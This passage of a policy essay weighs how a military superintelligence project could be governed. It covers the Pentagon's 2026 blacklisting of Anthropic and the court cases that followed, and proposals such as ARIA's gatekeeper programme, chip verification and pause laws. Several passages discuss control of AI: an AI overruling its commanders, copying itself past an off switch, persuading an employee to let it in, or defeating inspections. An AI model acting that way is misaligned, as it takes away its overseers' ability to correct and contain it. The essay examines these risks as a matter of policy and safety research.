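The nuclear comparison works less well for a particular order. Suppose a president wants to stop an enemy fleet from leaving port. To order a nuclear strike, the president would choose from plans officers had already prepared. Codes would prove the order was genuine, and at least two officers would have to act together to launch a missile. Everyone involved would know roughly what the missile would do.

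If the president gave the same order to a superintelligence, the people approving it could confirm who had sent it and agree with its aim, but they wouldn't know how the system would achieve that aim. It might jam the harbour gates, forge messages from the enemy's admirals or cut off power to the whole city, including its hospitals.

Their approval would mean little unless they saw the plan as well as the order. If the plan had thousands of steps and changed every minute, they would need another AI to summarise it, and would have to trust that AI too. The project could limit the system to a short list of prepared actions, but would then lose much of the benefit of a superintelligence. Harris and Harris recognise that nuclear operators have far fewer options than someone writing instructions for an AI, and leave open how a project should check such instructions.

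They also point out that authority to launch nuclear weapons is sometimes delegated to commanders so that they can respond quickly. A superintelligence project could similarly let cyber operators make narrow, urgent decisions. This would help in a fast-moving attack, but it would also mean that more people could misuse the system.

Nuclear procedures are least useful as a model for orders aimed at a country's own citizens. Codes and keys mostly prevent officers or intruders from launching without permission. They don't restrain a president, who can order a launch alone. If a president told a superintelligence to find the organisers of protests against the government and disrupt their plans, the order would carry valid codes. The public would depend on someone in the chain of command understanding the order and refusing it, or on someone outside finding out.

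Forethought would build some of this refusal into the AI by training it to follow the law and not to help with a coup. But people who worry about loss of control fear an AI that overrules its commanders. One compromise would be to let the AI decline an order and report it, but take no further action. A defence ministry might not accept even that. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted a company over much weaker limits, which existed only in a contract.

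### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning lethal force without human control. In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

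Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the Pentagon's lawful operations.

Pentagon officials also distrusted the company. Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering, said that Anthropic had suggested officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use.

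On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

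Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Under that rule, a firm that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

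In early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, and the government then removed labels and let staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

In her final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law, which is about adversaries who might sabotage a military system. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin noted that on 4 March,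 just after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the Pentagon's choice of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Claude is a black box, but in the California case the government had conceded that it was no riskier than other black-box models.

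The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read that law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not alter the models already in use, but it would train their replacements, and the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber".

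Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts could reach different results partly because the laws define the risk differently. They also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against a critic, while the Washington majority thought it was responding to a supplier that had rejected an essential contract term.

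On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

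The government has still continued to work with Anthropic. The NSA reportedly began using the company's Mythos model in the spring, and the company signed the White House accord on AI safety four days after losing in Washington.

### Should a company or the government set the limits?

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court majority in Washington held that weighing the risks of military technology was up to the president and the defence secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If one company can refuse to support autonomous weapons, another could refuse to help defend an ally it dislikes.

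Thayer (2026) argues on practical grounds, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that armed forces face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. An officer can't plan an operation around software if its maker might object halfway through.

The best argument for the company is that it knows where its product fails. A parachute maker can refuse to supply parachutes for jumps from heights where they don't open reliably, even if the jumps are legal. Anthropic made much the same argument about lethal autonomous warfare.

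It argued that legality is a weak limit on surveillance, because the law rests on the assumption that there are too few people to do the watching. Total Information Awareness would have flagged far more innocent people than investigators could have looked into. An AI system could look into all of them, perhaps using location records that an agency had bought legally. The agency's own lawyers would also decide what was lawful, possibly in secret.

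Thayer's argument is strong against a company that wants to decide case by case, but weaker against a fixed limit that the customer knew about when it signed. Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability, where it has evidence that outsiders lack. On surveillance, it understands what its models can do but has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. Congress, whose members are also elected, could settle both questions by law.

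A company's refusal is a limited check, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. A state programme would lack even that check. The agency that wanted to watch people or remove soldiers from decisions to kill would also write the system's rules, and only its own staff would be able to object.

### What can engineers refuse?

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven's drone software, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons.

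The protest changed Google's policy but did not stop Maven. Palantir and other companies continued the work. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025 and now supplies Gemini to the Pentagon.

Some engineers still object, as some did to Strategic Computing in the 1980s. In the Washington case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. But OpenAI had already signed its agreement with the Pentagon.

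Engineers' bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace. In 2018 Google had reason to fear losing skilled AI staff to its competitors. If AI takes over more of the engineering, a dozen resignations will matter less, and a project that needs only a few loyal engineers could ignore such resignations completely.

Secrecy would weaken engineers' position further. Employees who leave a company can usually explain why in public, at least in general terms, but someone who left a classified programme could go to prison for describing what was wrong with it. The legal protection that Harris and Harris propose would therefore need to include a safe way to reach people outside the project, such as members of Congress with security clearances.

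### Public ownership

Worry about unaccountable power can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that the public should own the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman makes this case from the political left. He argues that a handful of executives control "a weapon of mass destruction" that could also destroy many office jobs. The public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors. He calls this a question of sovereignty, and wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners.

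Some readers thought an earlier version of his proposal was a bailout. One told him that France had made large payments to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. American courts would almost certainly require compensation too, but his democratic argument does not depend on the amount. If a technology can change everyone's life, it is reasonable to want everyone to have a vote on who controls it.

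The main objection to nationalisation is that it could hand the system to the security agencies. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use to obtain Claude without restrictions. The president would decide how to apply the Act, and might well put the Pentagon in charge. Ackerman objects that the AI industry is becoming embedded in the "Security State", so a takeover could worsen one of the problems he wants to solve.

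Congress could instead create a publicly owned civilian corporation with an independent board, published rules on what its models may do and a ban on military orders that bypass the board. This would give voters some influence over the system without giving the president direct command of it. In an emergency, a president might still try to replace or ignore the board. The board could resist only if the courts supported it and the engineers refused to work without its approval.

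## What else could defence money buy?

Critics of a secret race to superintelligence mostly accept that advanced AI is a security problem, but they would spend the money differently. Some of their proposals would be useful even if nobody built a superintelligence.

### An open Apollo programme

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) calls for a national AGI programme modelled on Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the first head of what is now the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office. They argue that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that a secret military programme would destroy that trust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but is still associated with the bomb. High construction costs have also hurt nuclear power, so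 the example only partly supports their argument.

Their programme has seven aims. The government would help small businesses use AI, through local advice offices like those that taught farmers new methods. It would fund uses of AI in health care and education, and research into alternatives to the transformer in case China finds a better design first. It would also pay for safety and security research, shared data and new power stations, and negotiate with China to stop the competition from escalating.

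Chessen and Martell set no budget, but they estimate that Apollo cost about $100 billion a year on today's scale. The Pentagon would be an odd source of money for much of this, but it could reasonably pay for the safety research, the alternative designs and the protection of models.

The programme would be open about its aims but not its model weights, which Chessen and Martell want to guard against theft. It might still not reassure China. Apollo was a contest with the Soviet Union, and its guidance and propulsion technology had military uses. An open civilian programme would probably cause less alarm than a data centre run by the military, because Chinese officials could read its budget and follow the hearings. But if it built AGI and continued beyond it, it would face the same problem of control as a secret programme.

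### A programme limited to controllable systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, wants governments to forbid AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that they encourage AI that lacks at least one of these qualities, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist but can do nothing else.

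He proposes a state "Apollo project" with four parts. The government would build security mechanisms into AI chips and develop ways to prove mathematically that a system has a particular feature, such as a working off switch. It would use AI to rewrite existing software in a form that engineers can prove secure. It would also invest in AI for science, as the Genesis Mission now does.

The chip work would help enforce legal limits. In Aguirre's example, no company could use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model. The 100,000 chips in xAI's first Colossus would need nearly four months at their theoretical top speed to reach that total. Any cluster with the power of about 1,000 such chips would have to report its work to a remote controller and regularly receive permission to continue. An international agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

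The mathematical proofs are the least certain part. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre himself calls extending this to AI very ambitious. Even a proof that a switch cuts the power would not show that an operator would press it in time, or that the system had not copied itself elsewhere.

Aguirre also argues that an American Manhattan Project would hardly speed up AI, because companies already spend so much, but would prompt China to start its own. The claim about speed is plausible at current levels of investment, unless the project combined the companies' work.

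### Safeguarded AI in Britain

Britain has applied DARPA's methods to AI safety through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian body modelled on DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million.

The original idea was that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper". Suppose an AI system proposed a new way to balance a power grid. The gatekeeper would have a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must not happen, such as overloading a line. The AI would have to supply evidence that its plan kept the risk of these events below a set limit, and a simpler program would check that evidence. Operators would need to trust the model and the list, but not the AI.

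Part of the money was for a team, to be chosen by competition, that would develop specialised AI for this work. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said he had realised that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because frontier models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. A colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and ARIA cancelled it shortly before applications closed.

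In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million it saved to tools for producing and checking proofs. She says ARIA also made the change because countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA had also hoped that developers would not release high-risk models openly, since a gatekeeper offers no protection from a model that anyone can run without one.

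Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser, and the programme concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. The precedent is a DARPA programme called HACMS, in which software that had been mathematically proved correct withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

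ARIA managed the change well by stopping before it had awarded the money, whereas DARPA gave up Joshua Elliott's text-reading software only after four years. The programme is less encouraging as evidence about superintelligence. Within about 18 months, progress at frontier companies had overtaken part of its plan, and the programme then stopped trying to make gatekeepers the normal way to use powerful AI. Ammann still lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

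### Defences against AI-enabled attack

Secure software is worth paying for no matter which country leads in AI, because it protects hospitals from criminals as well as foreign armies. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the United States must act quickly. According to most assessments it cites, China will match the cyber abilities of the newest frontier models in slightly less than a year, if it has not already.

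Defence money would probably help most with fixing software flaws. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were better at finding flaws than at fixing them, so paying engineers to test and install patches may achieve more than another contest.

Encryption also needs attention. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Armed forces take years to change the encryption in their equipment, so they benefit from finding such weaknesses early.

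DARPA has experience with biological defences too. In 2013 it awarded the biotechnology company Moderna up to $25 million to develop messenger RNA medicines, years before Covid-19 made the technique famous. Faster vaccine development would help against both natural pathogens and those designed with AI.

Defences can fail if the attacker improves faster than the defender. A superintelligence might find new flaws faster than people could patch them, or persuade an employee to let it in. Proofs help with flaws by ruling out whole classes of error in advance, but they don't stop an employee from being persuaded.

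### What would an agreement have to measure?

A treaty to limit superintelligence would need a way to detect violations. ARPA has done similar work. From 1959 its Vela programme developed instruments to detect nuclear explosions, and its first satellites reached orbit in October 1963, a week after a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere took effect. But a nuclear explosion produces a flash and shock waves that instruments can detect from far away, while a chip training a forbidden model looks much like a chip doing other work.

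*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides chip monitoring into three tasks: watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones and finding any a country has hidden. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

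Hidden chips are the hardest part of verifying an AI agreement. Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to locate data centres containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It identified the owners of most of the rest but not the buildings that house them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. But satellites are reliable only for data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. If better algorithms let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips, a hidden site could look like an ordinary warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on a search for rogue data centres.

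Inspectors would want to know how much computing each chip they can visit has done, whether it was used to train a model or answer questions, and whether the owner left anything out of the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips.

| What inspectors could use | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Privately owned machines and work split among companies |
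| Power meters | Total activity at a site | A way to tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that classifies activity | Whether chips are training AI, with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests | Tests against owners who disguise their work |
| Counters inside chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Protection against tampering, and working prototypes of secure versions |

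Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Even if work started now, they might not be in general use until between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks they do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see when someone has tried to tamper with them. International nuclear inspectors work on the same principle.

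Trust is another difficulty, because China would not want to rely on an American chip to check its data centres, nor would the United States want to rely on a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network connections of a group of chips and records the traffic, so that inspectors can later check the record against the owner's account. The device is still a schematic design.

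Governments are more likely to sign an agreement that limits AI training but allows ordinary uses than one that requires a complete shutdown. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, since an inspector can confirm that the power is off, but checking limits on training requires technology that is still missing. Defence money could pay for prototypes and for people to try to break them. China might suspect a device that DARPA had designed alone, so joint tests and published designs would help.

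Governments would also need this technology before they had superintelligence, because a very capable AI might find ways to defeat the inspections.

### Proposals to slow or forbid the work

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories believe these methods and rules do not yet exist, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Their request is largely for research, including verification work that a defence agency could fund.

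Dario Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants a law to slow the most dangerous stage. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit it to mandatory tests and give outside evaluators access much like that of employees. The government could block a release or a training run. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one. The law would also moderate the pace of the whole industry.

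Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and the difference gives some idea of how much competition limits what a company will do alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would ruin smaller developers. This is reasonable, because costly audits would make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier, although the waiting period would restrict the leaders most, including Anthropic. He also argued that the rules could not work for the many small models that businesses customise. That objection is weaker if the rules cover only frontier models, as Amodei proposes.

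The other worry is that China would not wait. Its best downloadable model is about three months behind the American frontier. A 90-day wait would use up only part of that lead, because researchers could continue with the previous model in the meantime, but the loss would recur with each new generation. Amodei's answer is to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, block its remote use of foreign data centres and protect American methods from theft. These measures might preserve the lead, but they could make China less willing to cooperate on safety, which he also wants.

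A bill from Sanders and Casar would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could be forced to close, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek similar bans abroad.

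Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that staff at several AI companies support the bill but that it faces long odds. It will lapse when Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but any strict AI law would probably need enough Republican votes to override a Trump veto. Another weakness is the bill's low threshold, which could outlaw a useful office assistant along with a superintelligence. A ban would also have to bind defence agencies, or they could continue the work in secret.

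### Comparing the options

The table shows whether each option would still help if superintelligence were far off, if a rival broke an agreement, or if controlling the system proved impossible. Nobody knows which of these, if any, will turn out to be true.

| Option | Far off | Rival cheats | Control impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Apollo programme | Yes, through energy, data and wider use of AI | Partly, by keeping the United States competitive | No, unless it stops short of superintelligence |
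| Aguirre's programme | Yes, through secure software | Partly, by making attacks harder | Partly, through chips that help to enforce limits |
| Defences, including Safeguarded AI | Yes | Yes, except perhaps against a superintelligence | Very little |
| Verification research | Partly, though some methods would go out of date | Yes, if it can find hidden chips | Yes, by supporting a halt |
| Amodei's plan | Partly, through testing and better security | Partly, if export controls work | Only if the government blocks further training |
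| Ban on superintelligence | Hardly, and a broad one could be costly | Not without verification | Yes, if other countries join |

Defences are the safest purchase because they do not depend on accurate forecasts or cooperation from rivals. They help least in the worst case, where the only remedy is not to build the system. A ban is most useful in that case, but it depends on verification. Without verification, a government that obeyed the ban would have to trust its rivals or threaten to sabotage their data centres.

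Verification research is useful to governments that want a ban, because they need to catch cheats, and also to those that want to stay ahead, because they need to know what their rivals are doing. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, however, secure counters will not be ready, and an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and switching machines off.
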